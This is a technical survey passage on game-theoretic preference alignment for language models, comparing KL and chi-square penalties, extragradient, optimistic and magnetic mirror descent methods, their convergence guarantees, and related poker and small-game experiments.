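| Chi-square | 0.011 | 2% |

The chi-square penalty does best here because B is a hundred times rarer than the better response in the first game, and this penalty grows in proportion to 1/μ(y) rather than to its logarithm. It would suppress an excellent response just as strongly if that response were equally rare.

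There is also a general reason to use it when the preference model is the weak point. If the model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from μ is e, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds its error on the win rate between π and π' by

e × √((1 + χ²(π‖μ)) (1 + χ²(π'‖μ))).

The preference model's average accuracy therefore remains informative for a policy with a small chi-square divergence. Tang and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2024) on the importance of this divergence in handling uncertainty.

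### Which penalties stop the circling

With infinitely small steps, the argument for the KL penalty works for any convex R. The identity removes the win rates from the change in KL divergence, and what remains is

d/dt KL(π*_R‖π) = −τ Σ (π(y) − π*_R(y)) (r(y) − r*(y)),

where π*_R is the regularized equilibrium, and r(y) and r*(y) are the slopes of the penalty in the probability of y at the current policy and at the equilibrium. For a convex penalty this sum is never negative, so the divergence cannot grow. If the penalty is strictly convex, like all those in the table, the sum is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, and the policy cannot keep circling at a fixed distance.

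A constant rate of decay requires a stronger assumption. Tang and colleagues assume that the sum is at least KL(π‖π*_R) + KL(π*_R‖π), which is its value for the reverse KL, and that the same inequality holds for every pair of policies. They then use the theorem on magnetic mirror descent to show that the last iterate converges linearly when η ≤ τ. They say that, among the penalties they test, only the forward KL violates the assumption.

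This assumption fails for the chi-square divergence. For example, with two responses, a uniform μ, and the policies (0.01, 0.99) and (0.001, 0.999), the two KL divergences between the policies add up to about 0.021, but the corresponding sum for the chi-square penalty is only about 0.0006. This happens because the slope of log π becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, while the slope of the chi-square penalty stays finite. The assumption also fails for the reverse divergence, χ²(μ‖π), when the policy produces some responses much more often than μ does.

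A mixture of the two KL penalties satisfies the inequality up to a constant factor. Tang and colleagues prove that the sum for a KL(π‖μ) + b KL(μ‖π) is at least a times the sum for the reverse KL, because the forward part is convex and so contributes a nonnegative amount. The reverse part therefore ensures linear convergence, however large the forward part is.

### What RSPO's experiments can tell

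Tang and colleagues' experiments with SPPO, their unregularized starting point, give evidence that a pull toward μ can help. When they ran SPPO for nine iterations instead of three on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the third iteration produced the best model. They suspect that later iterations exploit errors in the preference model, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. Adding the mixed penalty raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three iterations from 28.5% to 35.4%. With the best penalty for each model, the win rate rose from 38.8% to 43.7% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 50.5% to 51.8% on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

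A different and much larger model judges AlpacaEval, so these scores do not simply measure agreement with the preference model used in training. The penalty may partly make up for a weak preference model, which would also explain why, on Llama 3, RSPO with the 0.4-billion-parameter preference model performed about as well as SPPO with an 8-billion-parameter one. The comparison favours RSPO, though, because Tang and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight but ran SPPO with its default settings.

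The penalties also made responses more varied. Tang and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt and measured their overlap with Self-BLEU, which is lower when responses are more diverse. After three iterations, the score was 0.758 for SPPO, 0.739 with the chi-square penalty, 0.714 with the mixed penalty and 0.691 with the reverse KL penalty. This matches the theory, in which a regularized equilibrium divides probability among equally good responses in proportion to μ instead of collapsing onto one.

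When Tang and colleagues used the forward KL alone, stronger penalties lowered the win rate. They attribute this to the forward KL violating the convexity assumption. That explanation is doubtful, since the flow with a forward KL penalty still approaches its equilibrium, and chi-square violates the assumption too.

None of these experiments measures how much bias the penalty causes, and the weights suggest that the equilibrium contributes little to the gains. With a reverse KL penalty, setting the gradient of the RSPO loss to zero shows that a policy that no longer changes is a regularized equilibrium with strength τ = λ/(2η). The mixed penalty uses λ = 0.5 for its reverse part, which gives τ = 0.00025 if RSPO keeps SPPO's step size of η = 1,000, as its design as an add-on to SPPO implies. At that strength, a response that wins one percentage point more often than another could multiply its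 relative odds by e^40. The equilibrium could therefore lie very far from μ, and three short iterations cannot reach it. The penalty more likely helped by limiting how far the model drifted during training.

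## Extragradient and optimistic updates

A KL penalty makes the last policy converge by changing the game, which biases the equilibrium. Extragradient and optimistic methods keep the original game and change the update rule. Plain mirror descent responds to the opponent's current policy, but in self-play both players update at once, so each response is one step out of date. Extragradient and optimistic methods respond to an estimate of the opponent's next policy.

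### Aiming at the next policy

An ideal version would use win rates against the next policy itself:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η w_{t+1}(y)).

Suppose some equilibrium π* uses every response, so that it wins exactly half the time against any policy. Taking logarithms, multiplying by π_{t+1}(y) − π*(y) and summing over y then gives an exact equation:

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) = KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t).

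Every step brings the policy closer to equilibrium, whatever the step size. But w_{t+1} depends on π_{t+1}, so each step requires solving the equilibrium equation of the regularized game, with the current policy as the reference and τ = 1/η.

The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, approximates this step with two ordinary ones:

1. Take a mirror descent step from π_t to a trial policy.
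2. Measure the win rate w̃_t(y) of every response against the trial policy.
3. Go back to π_t and step from there with the new win rates, so that π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η w̃_t(y)).

On the three-response cycle, we again start from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) with η = 1. The plain step gives the trial policy (0.498, 0.220, 0.282), whose KL divergence from the equilibrium is 0.0605. Against this policy, the three responses win 46.9%, 39.2% and 63.9% of the time. Updating the starting policy with these win rates gives (0.486, 0.225, 0.288), which lowers the KL divergence from 0.0566 to 0.0530. Solving the ideal equation exactly would lower it to 0.0529, so looking ahead once achieves nearly the same reduction.

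An extragradient step changes the KL divergence by log Σ π_t(y) exp(η(w̃_t(y) − 1/2)). In a plain step the average exponent is zero, so the logarithm is positive by Jensen's inequality. Here the average exponent is negative, because the trial policy comes from a mirror descent step, which always produces a policy that beats its predecessor. The current policy wins only 49.2% of the time against the trial policy. That lowers the KL divergence by 0.0078, while the Jensen effect raises it by 0.0042. For small η the two effects are about η² and η²/2 times the variance of the win rates, so an extragradient step lowers the divergence by about as much as a plain step raises it.

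The gain also vanishes as the step size goes to zero. Near the equilibrium of the cycle, an extragradient step cuts the KL divergence by about 7.6% at η = 1 but only 0.08% at η = 0.1. With infinitely small steps, the method follows the closed orbit again.

Each extragradient step needs two measurements of the win rates. For a language model, the second one means generating fresh responses from the trial policy and having someone judge them. Optimistic methods avoid this by extrapolating. If the win rates moved from w_{t−1} to w_t, the method guesses that they will move by the same amount again, to 2w_t − w_{t−1}, and responds to that:

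π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η(2w_t(y) − w_{t−1}(y))).

Optimistic multiplicative weights has no earlier measurement at the first step, so it takes a plain step. On the cycle, this raises the KL divergence to 0.0605, which then falls to 0.0581 and 0.0536. For a fair comparison, each method should get the same number of measurements, here six, and start from the same divergence, 0.0566.

| Method | Steps taken | KL from equilibrium |
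|---|---|---|
| Plain mirror descent | 6 | 0.087 |
| Extragradient | 3 | 0.0457 |
| Optimistic | 6 | 0.0405 |

The optimistic update does slightly better here, but near this equilibrium it converges only for step sizes η below 2, while extragradient converges up to about 3.5.

### Linear convergence that can take very long

*Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proves that the last policy of optimistic multiplicative weights converges in two-player zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. In the proof, the KL divergence falls until the policy enters a neighbourhood of the equilibrium where the update is a contraction. The proof requires an extremely small step size and gives no explicit rate. *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee et al., 2020) also assumes a unique equilibrium, but proves linear convergence with a fixed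 step size that is the same for every game.

The factor by which the error shrinks depends on the game, though, and can be very close to 1. For a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next with probabilities 1/2 + a, 1/2 + b and 1/2 + c, a step near the equilibrium cuts the KL divergence by a fraction of about η²abc/(a + b + c). With η = 1/8, a tenfold reduction takes about 1,800 steps if each response always beats the next, and about 180,000 if it does so 55% of the time.

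Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that the slow last-iterate convergence of optimistic multiplicative weights comes from the method itself, not from a loose analysis. For any number of steps, there is a game with two choices per player in which the method still has a large duality gap after that many steps. The result covers a family of optimistic methods that choose a policy from the running total of past payoffs.

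Their games are not symmetric, but a preference game can show the same behaviour. Suppose that response 1 always beats 2 and 2 always beats 3, but 3 beats 1 only 51 to 49. The equilibrium is about (0.495, 0.010, 0.495). Start optimistic multiplicative weights from the uniform policy with η = 1, where the gap is 0.33:

- Response 1 quickly takes about 80% of the probability, and response 2 collapses, because it loses to response 1.
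- With response 2 gone, response 3 catches up with response 1 by only 0.01 nats per step. The two draw level around step 180, when the gap is about 0.01 and training looks finished.
- Response 3 then overtakes response 1. Response 2 beats response 3, but by now its probability is around 10^−15, and it needs another 150 steps or so to recover.
- By step 340, the policy gives response 3 more than 80% of the probability, and the gap is about 0.67, twice what it was at the start.

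If response 3 beat response 1 by 50.1 to 49.9, all this would take roughly ten times as long. Looking ahead doesn't help, because the win rates barely change from one step to the next during the slow stretch. The delay comes from the running total, in which response 2 has a deficit of about 35 nats that later updates must make up. An optimistic method based on ordinary gradients avoids this problem because it adjusts the probabilities directly and sets them to zero when they would go negative, which discards the deficit. Its last policy has a gap of order 1/√T in any game. Zhou and colleagues point out that language-model training cannot use this method, because setting probabilities directly requires a projection onto valid distributions, which is intractable for a neural network.

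Two results from 2025 strengthen the theory. In one, Chen, Zhou and Du studied optimistic multiplicative weights in preference games. They proved that the last policy converges linearly, after an initial phase, whenever some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, even if the equilibrium is not unique. Their analysis tracks how responses recover from exponentially small probabilities, as response 2 does above. For text, the condition on the equilibrium is a strong assumption, since the equilibrium would have to produce gibberish some of the time.

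In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues instead make the average policy the one that each player plays. An optimistic method produces policies π_1, …, π_t in the background, and each player plays only their running average. Win rates are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the method can recover the win rates against π_t as t times the win rates measured at step t minus t − 1 times those measured at step t − 1. The last policy played is then an average, with a gap of order log n / T after T steps for n responses. With language models, this brings back the difficulty of representing a mixture in one network. Recovering the win rates this way also magnifies noise, because an error of 0.01 in a measured win rate at step 100 becomes an error of about 1.

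### Looking ahead with a KL penalty

The KL penalty supplies the forgetting that optimistic multiplicative weights lacks. In the regularized game, each step multiplies the effect of all earlier win rates by 1 − ητ, so an old deficit fades. Zhou and colleagues combined the penalty with a look ahead in Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO), a simplified form of an algorithm that Cen, Wei and Chi published in 2021. Its two updates are

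log π_{t+1/2}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η w_t(y) + constant,

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η w_{t+1/2}(y) + constant,

where w_{t+1/2} holds the win rates against the trial policy π_{t+1/2}. Both lines start from π_t, and they differ only in which opponent supplies the win rates. On the cycle with a uniform μ, η = 1 and τ = 0.1, one EGPO step from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) lowers the KL divergence from 0.0566 to 0.0420, while one Nash-MD step lowers it to 0.0489.

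With exact win rates, Zhou and colleagues proved that

KL(π*_τ‖π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π*_τ‖π_0).

The last policy converges linearly to the regularized equilibrium, without the leftover error that Nash-MD has at a constant step size. The trial policies obey the same bound up to a factor of 2. Noise in the win rates adds a constant to the bound but doesn't change the rate. Both updates can be written as gradient steps on a loss function, which matters when the policy is a neural network.

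The weak point is a condition on the step size, η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of responses. With a million responses, η could be at most 0.0000005, and for real text the guarantee would be worthless. The condition turns out to be much stricter than necessary. It comes from the part of the proof that bounds how much a change in one policy alters the win rates of another. Zhou and colleagues use a bound with a factor of n. But every entry of P lies within 1/2 of 1/2, and adding a constant to the whole table has no effect on differences between policies, so a factor of 1/2 is enough. With that replacement, and exact win rates, the rest of their argument goes through for any

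η ≤ 1/(τ + 1/2),

however many responses there are.

An independent result reaches the same limit. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use the factor of 1/2 in their analysis. The first version of that paper, under another title, introduced Nash Mirror Prox and proved that its KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium shrinks like (1 + 2τ)^(−N/2) after N preference queries, regardless of the number of responses. Nash Mirror Prox also takes a trial step and then a real one. In each step, it maximizes

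η Σ π(y) w(y) − ητ KL(π‖μ) − KL(π‖π_t),

using the win rates against π_t the first time and against the trial policy the second time. Working out the solution shows that this is an EGPO step with step size η/(1 + ητ). At η = 2 this equals 1/(τ + 1/2), exactly the limit above, and the KL divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 + 2τ per step. Each step measures the win rates twice, which accounts for the N/2. A "query" in this rate is therefore a measurement of every response's win rate, and one human verdict supplies far less than that.

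For a run that starts at μ, this gives much smaller step counts than the Nash-MD bounds. Reaching a KL divergence of 0.1 takes at most 22 steps at τ = 0.1 and 314 steps at τ = 0.01, while the improved Nash-MD bound, which uses Hoeffding's lemma, gives 500 and 50,000. The gap remains large after doubling the extragradient counts for the second measurement, and it grows as τ shrinks because the extragradient bound scales with 1/τ and the Nash-MD bound with 1/τ².

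With a penalty, the look-ahead step is not strictly necessary. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a last-iterate guarantee for ordinary mirror descent in the regularized game, with a carefully chosen step size. The rate depends on how far the preference table is from being additive, meaning a sum of one term for each of the two responses. In an additive table, the opponent's policy does not affect how much better one response is than another, so the updates cannot cycle. If the departure from additivity is small enough relative to the penalty, the method converges even with an infinite step size, which replaces the policy with its regularized best reply at each update.

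Plain mirror descent needs small steps when preferences are cyclic and the penalty is weak. On the cycle with τ = 0.01, it converges near the equilibrium only for η below about 0.24. At its best step size, 0.12, it needs about 1,900 steps to reduce the KL divergence tenfold, while extragradient at η = 1 needs 23 steps. Extragradient's advantage nearly disappears at τ = 0.1. There, with η = 1, two Nash-MD steps cut the divergence by 23% near the equilibrium, and one EGPO step, which uses the same number of measurements, cuts it by 27%.

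The current version of Tiapkin and colleagues' paper replaces Mirror Prox with a method closer to the ideal step. An outer loop penalizes distance from both μ and the previous outer policy, and an inner loop of self-play approximately solves the resulting game. They made the change after analysing self-play with a parameterized policy, such as a network. Their convergence proof for plain self-play required the penalty to exceed a threshold, and the outer loop removes that requirement.

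### The original game in about 1/ε steps

To reach a gap of ε in the original game, Zhou and colleagues start EGPO at a uniform μ and set τ to ε/(4 log n), the value given earlier. They show that the last policy has a gap of at most ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηε), up to logarithmic factors. Among the preference-game methods they compare, they list EGPO as the only one with a finite-time guarantee that the last policy converges to the original equilibrium.

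With their own step size, the number of steps also grows in proportion to n, the number of possible texts. With the larger step size, it depends on log n instead. For texts of 100 tokens, with log n ≈ 1,082 and ε = 0.1, τ is about 0.00002, η is about 2, and the KL divergence has to fall from at most 1,082 to 0.00125. That takes about 300,000 steps, compared with about 750 billion for Nash-MD by the same reasoning. Both numbers assume exact updates of a separate probability for every possible text, so even 300,000 steps is far from feasible. A better reference than the uniform one would reduce the number further.

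### ONPO and its disputed guarantee

Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO) brings optimism to language models without a KL penalty toward μ. Its developers, largely the team behind INPO, are Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. ONPO keeps two policies. A base policy π' takes ordinary mirror descent steps using the latest win rates, and the policy that generates responses takes one extra step from π' with those same win rates, as a guess at the next ones:

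π'_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y) exp(η w_t(y)), and then π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_{t+1}(y) exp(η w_t(y)).

Eliminating π' gives the optimistic update above. The practical version trains on single verdicts, as INPO does, but fits the network twice on the same set, first for the base policy and then for the policy that generates responses. The optimistic update therefore needs a second round of fitting but, unlike extragradient, no additional comparisons.

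The main theorem is that, for η ≤ 1/2, the uniform mixture of all the policies has a gap of at most 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the initial one. The order 1/T is usual for optimistic methods, but the √D cannot be right for large D. Suppose there are two responses, the better one always wins, and the initial model gives it a probability of e^−200, so D = 200. The bound implies a gap of at most 0.1 after 566 steps. But with η = 1/2, each step raises the log-odds of the better response by only a quarter of a nat. After 566 steps its probability is still about e^−58, so every policy in the mixture almost always gives the worse response and the gap is essentially 1. The usual proof gives 4D/T, which in this example guarantees a gap of 0.1 after 8,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for the plain self-play bound.

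Sources disagree about the last policy. In their comparison table, Zhou and colleagues credit ONPO with convergence of the average only, while its developers claim linear convergence of the last policy. Both are accurate, for different versions of the paper. The February 2025 version has no last-iterate theorem for ONPO. It even warns that last-iterate convergence may fail for plain mirror descent without KL terms in the game. In the version for the NeurIPS conference later that year, Zhang and colleagues added a theorem: if the equilibrium π* is unique and η ≤ 1/8, then KL(π*‖π_t) is at most of order C^(−t), for some constant C > 1. They take the proof from Wei, Lee and colleagues. So ONPO does have a last-iterate guarantee, under conditions that matter:

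- **Uniqueness.** Two equally good phrasings of the best answer are enough to violate it.
- **The constant.** The theorem does not say how large C is, and in games like the one with the 51-to-49 majority it is barely above 1.
- **The step size.** In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues vary η from about 67 to 200, more than 500 times the theorem's limit even at the low end, and they describe runs of about three iterations as typical.

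The KL penalty toward μ in the regularized game limits how far the policy can move in total, and optimism does not. The argument that optimism makes this penalty unnecessary, because the update already keeps each policy close to the one before, holds only for a single step. Over a whole run, small steps in a constant direction can take the policy arbitrarily far from the initial model. In the two-response example, the better response eventually dominates despite starting with probability e^−200.

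### Optimism over whole conversations

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) extends optimistic updates to conversations with several turns. People compare the two conversations after every turn, rather than only at the end as in the multi-turn game of Shani and colleagues. A player's payoff is the sum over the turns of the probability that people prefer its conversation so far, so a conversation that goes wrong early loses more than one that goes wrong at the end. The same setup covers mathematical reasoning, with each step of the solution as a turn.

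The two players hold separate conversations from the same opening prompt, and neither sees the other's. The usual methods for games with several moves don't apply, because they assume that both players observe a common state. The payoff is also not linear in the policy, because the probability of a late reply depends on everything the model wrote earlier. Wu, Viano and colleagues solve both problems by describing a policy through its occupancy measure, which gives the probability, at each turn, that the model reaches a particular conversation and then produces a particular reply. For a fixed opening prompt, the expected payoff is linear in each player's occupancy measure, so the problem again has the form of a matrix game, and the optimistic update applies with 2w_t − w_{t−1} as before. Dividing the probability of a conversation and reply by the probability of reaching that conversation recovers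 the policy.

For H turns, their algorithm, OMPO, reaches a gap of order ε after

10 H log(1/d) / (ηε)

updates, where d is a lower bound on the reference policy's occupancy measure. Their non-optimistic version needs 16 H⁴ log(1/p)/ε² updates, where p is a lower bound on the reference's probability of any reply. Suppose a conversation has five replies, each with a probability of at least e^−200 under the reference, so that d is about e^−1000. For ε = 0.1, the first formula gives about 700,000 updates and the second about 200 million. On ten small random grid worlds, where exact updates are possible, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates and the other method took 2,000.

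This guarantee is for an average policy, which OMPO computes from the mean of all the occupancy measures in the run. At each point in a conversation, the average policy weights past policies by how often they would have reached that point, which for language models again means running all of them. For actual language models, Wu, Viano and colleagues approximate the update and train for three iterations, so the theorem guarantees little about the model they end up with. They published a later version in a journal in 2026, and its main result is still the order 1/ε count.

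## Magnetic mirror descent, from poker to preferences

Magnetic mirror descent also makes the last policy of self-play converge, and it measures win rates only once per step. It comes from research on games with hidden information, such as poker, where players have to randomize at equilibrium.

Kuhn poker, a toy version with three cards, shows why. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive a jack, a queen or a king. Suppose the first player checks and the second holds the jack, the worst card. The second player can win only by betting another chip and having the first player fold. A first player with a queen should always call if the second player always bluffs with the jack, and always fold if the second player never does. At equilibrium, the second player bets with every king and with one jack in three, so a first player with a queen who faces a bet is facing a bluff one time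 in four. Calling risks one chip to win the three in the pot, so at those odds calling and folding are equally good.

Ordinary reinforcement learning by self-play does not settle on such mixtures. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) reviews the failures. Some methods learn a value for each move and play the highest-valued one, so they cannot randomize. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of moves directly, can randomize, but in self-play they generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically. Most researchers therefore adapted algorithms that have proven guarantees when strategies are stored in tables, such as fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which minimizes regret separately at every decision a player can face. The guarantees for these algorithms apply only to the average of past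 policies.

A preference game belongs to the same class, because both players answer at once and neither sees the other's response.

### A mirror step with a magnet

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) introduced magnetic mirror descent in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*. In the notation used here, the next policy is the π that maximizes

Σ π(y) w_t(y) − τ KL(π‖μ) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t).

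The first two terms are the player's own part of the payoff in the regularized game, and the third keeps the new policy close to the current one. The reference policy μ is the magnet. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log π_{t+1}(y) = (log π_t(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η w_t(y)) / (1 + ητ) + constant.

The term log π_t(y) carries over what the policy has learned, ητ log μ(y) pulls the policy toward the magnet, and η w_t(y) raises the probability of responses that win. Dividing by 1 + ητ turns the first two terms into a weighted average of log π_t(y) and log μ(y), and it reduces the influence of older win rates with each update. With τ = 0, the update is ordinary mirror descent. With a very large η, the log π_t(y) term becomes negligible, and the new policy is close to the regularized best reply to π_t.

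On the three-response cycle, one step from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) with a uniform magnet, η = 1 and τ = 0.1 gives (0.483, 0.229, 0.288). Before normalization, the new log-probabilities are 0.91 times the old ones, plus 0.09 times the magnet's, plus 0.91 times the win rates. The KL divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.0566 to 0.0500, whereas the same step without the magnet raised it to 0.0605.

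### The speed limit

Sokota and colleagues proved that, with exact payoffs,

KL(π*_τ‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*_τ‖π_t) / (1 + ητ), provided η ≤ τ/L².

Here L is the game's smoothness, which equals the largest absolute value in the payoff table. It measures how much a change in one player's policy can change the other player's payoffs. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so L is at most 1 and the limit is η ≤ τ. As with the extragradient bound, subtracting 1/2 from every entry of a preference table lowers L to 1/2 and raises the limit to η ≤ 4τ.

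The proof shows where the limit comes from:

1. Suppose that a step used the win rates against the next policy. The win rates would then neither raise nor lower the divergence. The penalty would lower it by at least ητ (KL(π*_τ‖π_{t+1}) + KL(π_{t+1}‖π*_τ)), and the third term of the update would lower it by a further KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t).
2. The actual step uses the win rates against the current policy. This mismatch can raise the divergence by at most KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + η²L² KL(π_{t+1}‖π*_τ).
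3. The KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) terms cancel. The penalty covers the rest of the mismatch if η²L² ≤ ητ, which is the limit on the step size. What remains is (1 + ητ) KL(π*_τ‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*_τ‖π_t).

A weak penalty can therefore offset the error only when the step size is small, and a small step size reduces the penalty's effect per step. At the largest step size the theorem allows, the divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 + 4τ² per step, so halving τ roughly quadruples the number of steps. The table gives the number of steps that guarantees a KL divergence of at most 0.1 for a run that starts at μ, next to the extragradient guarantee of Tiapkin and colleagues.

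| τ | Largest η in the theorem | Steps, magnetic mirror descent | Steps, extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 100 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 15,500 | 314 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 2.1 million | 4,300 |

Each extragradient step requires measuring the win rates twice, but doubling the last column to account for this barely changes the comparison at small τ. The reasoning that gave 300,000 extragradient steps to reach a gap of 0.1 in the original game, with 100-token texts and a uniform reference, gives about 6 billion steps here.

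The advantage of magnetic mirror descent over Nash-MD grows as the target gets tighter. At τ = 0.1, tightening the target from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises the improved Nash-MD count from 500 steps to 500,000. The count for magnetic mirror descent rises only from 100 to 276, because each further tenfold reduction adds the same number of steps.

In some games, the update converges with larger steps than the theorem allows. On the cycle with a weak penalty, for example, it converges near the equilibrium for η up to about 24τ.

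### The same update in ordinary reinforcement learning

Sokota and colleagues also proved that magnetic mirror descent with step size η is equivalent to ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game with step size η/(1 + ητ). Substituting this smaller step size into the regularized update from the section on the KL penalty gives the current policy a weight of 1 − ητ/(1 + ητ) = 1/(1 + ητ). This weight and the other two match those in the formula above.

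INPO's exact step is mirror descent on the regularized game, so the equivalence gives it a better guarantee than its own. The theorem on magnetic mirror descent covers the same tabular update with a constant step size, gives a linear rate, and needs no assumption about the log-ratios. However, the experiments used a step size of 200, far above the theorem's limit of about 0.0067 at INPO's τ of 1/600.

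The equivalence also connects magnetic mirror descent to the reinforcement learning that developers already use for language models. In RLHF with a KL penalty, a response y effectively gets a reward of r(y) − τ log(π_t(y)/μ(y)), and the algorithm takes a small step toward responses with higher reward. Magnetic mirror descent does the same with the win rate w_t(y) in place of the fixed score r(y). Wang and colleagues use this to build a variant of Magnetic Preference Optimization that puts the KL penalty into the reward, as standard RLHF does.

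The remaining difference is how each algorithm keeps its steps small. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method in RLHF, usually clips updates that change a probability too much. An older version instead penalizes KL(π_t‖π), whereas magnetic mirror descent penalizes KL(π‖π_t). Sokota and colleagues cite earlier work on simulated robots in which the direction of the KL penalty made little difference.

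### Small games, with and without a theorem

The test games of Sokota and colleagues that most resemble a preference game are four single-turn situations from a two-player version of Diplomacy, a board game in which players move simultaneously. Each player has between 35 and 50 options in three of them and four options in the other. With η = τ, the largest step their theorem allows for payoffs between 0 and 1, the policies converged linearly to the regularized equilibrium, and faster for larger τ. Magnetic mirror descent needed fewer payoff measurements than two algorithms that Cen, Wei and Chi published in 2021, including the one that EGPO simplifies. But each algorithm ran at the largest step its own theory allows, and all three were faster with larger steps, so the ranking partly reflects how conservative each theorem's step limit is.

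For games with several moves, the theorem requires a policy in sequence form, which lists the probability of each whole sequence of a player's own moves. This makes the expected payoff linear in each player's policy, as with the occupancy measures for conversations. A neural network normally outputs probabilities for one move at a time, and Sokota and colleagues had no convergence theorem for the algorithm when the policy is represented this way. They tested this version on Kuhn poker, the slightly larger Leduc poker, and small versions of two other games, with η = τ/10. It converged in all four, unevenly but at a roughly linear rate over long stretches. The limit was a slightly different regularized equilibrium, in which the penalty applies separately at each decision.

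To approach the original equilibrium, they shrank both τ and η in proportion to 1/√t. The last policy then kept improving at about the same pace as CFR's average policy, although CFR+, an improved version of CFR, did best. In Leduc poker, the regularized method in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* took 200,000 iterations to reduce exploitability to about 0.08, while magnetic mirror descent took fewer than 1,000. Exploitability is what a best-responding opponent wins on average when the players alternate who moves first. In a preference game where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, it equals the duality gap.

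No theorem supports the shrinking schedule. *NashDreamer* (September 2026) trains agents for hidden-information games inside a learned model of the game. It keeps the magnet fixed and uniform, and its appendix states that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent with a changing penalty or magnet. Wang and colleagues, however, claim a convergence result for a moving magnet.

### Larger games, and a second look at them

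Sokota and colleagues then trained neural networks on two games too large for tabular methods. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, players cannot see each other's marks. In Abrupt Dark Hex on a 3-by-3 board, each player tries to connect two opposite edges with hidden stones, and a player who chooses an occupied cell loses the turn. The comparison included PPO and neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which trains one network to beat the average opponent and another to imitate its own average play. Computing exact exploitability was impractical, so they trained a new opponent against each finished policy for 10 million steps and recorded how much it won. The figures below are averages over five runs.

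| Policy | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| PPO, 10 million steps | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| NFSP, 1 million steps | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| NFSP, 10 million steps | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, 1 million steps | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, 10 million steps | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In Dark Hex, which has no draws, the opponent won every game against the final PPO policies and about 60% of games against those from magnetic mirror descent. These scores are lower limits on how often each policy can be beaten, since a better opponent might have won more. The comparison was also uneven, because Sokota and colleagues tuned τ and η for their own method and left PPO and NFSP at default settings. But NFSP's software ruled out illegal moves in advance, while PPO and magnetic mirror descent had to learn to avoid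 them.

Rudolph and colleagues, including Samuel Sokota, returned to the comparison three years later. They suspected that PPO had done badly because nobody had tuned it properly. With a uniform magnet, the penalty in magnetic mirror descent acts as an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping play random. PPO usually has such a bonus too, but researchers choose its size for single-player problems, which need less randomness.

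To test this, they wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in about 30 to 90 seconds for five games, each with millions of situations a player can face. They compared seven algorithms. For each game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings with three runs each, then reran the best five settings with ten new runs each, for 7,000 runs in all. PPO, a related method called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent all started from the entropy bonus of the 2022 paper. These three performed about equally well, and none of the four more specialized algorithms beat them. Those four included NFSP and R-NaD, which also pulls the policy toward a reference.

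So the large advantage over PPO in 2022 probably came from the settings, and the exact form of the update seems to matter less in deep networks than in tables. The experiment does not show what happens without an entropy bonus, because the search multiplied default values by powers of two and so never set the bonus to zero for PPO, PPG or magnetic mirror descent.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Four of the five games are fairly similar, they tested only one algorithm from each rival family, and preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after the 10 million steps they allowed. A low score at that point is therefore weak evidence of where a policy would eventually settle.

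### When players see only samples

The linear rate assumes exact payoffs. Sokota and colleagues also ran the Diplomacy games with each player seeing only the payoff of the move it had drawn. They estimated that move's payoff by dividing the observed payoff by the move's probability, and set the estimate for every other move to zero. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy for rare moves. With steps that shrank like 1/√t, the policies still approached the regularized equilibrium, though no theorem explains why.

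Theory from 2026 shows how much slower convergence can be in this setting. *The Harder Path* (2026) runs KL-regularized mirror descent on such estimates, and the choice of τ trades speed against bias, as usual. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, study uncoupled players, who learn separately. In this case, the last policy's exploitability after t rounds cannot shrink faster than order t^(−1/4) in the worst case, and their method attains this rate up to logarithmic factors. At this rate, halving the exploitability takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

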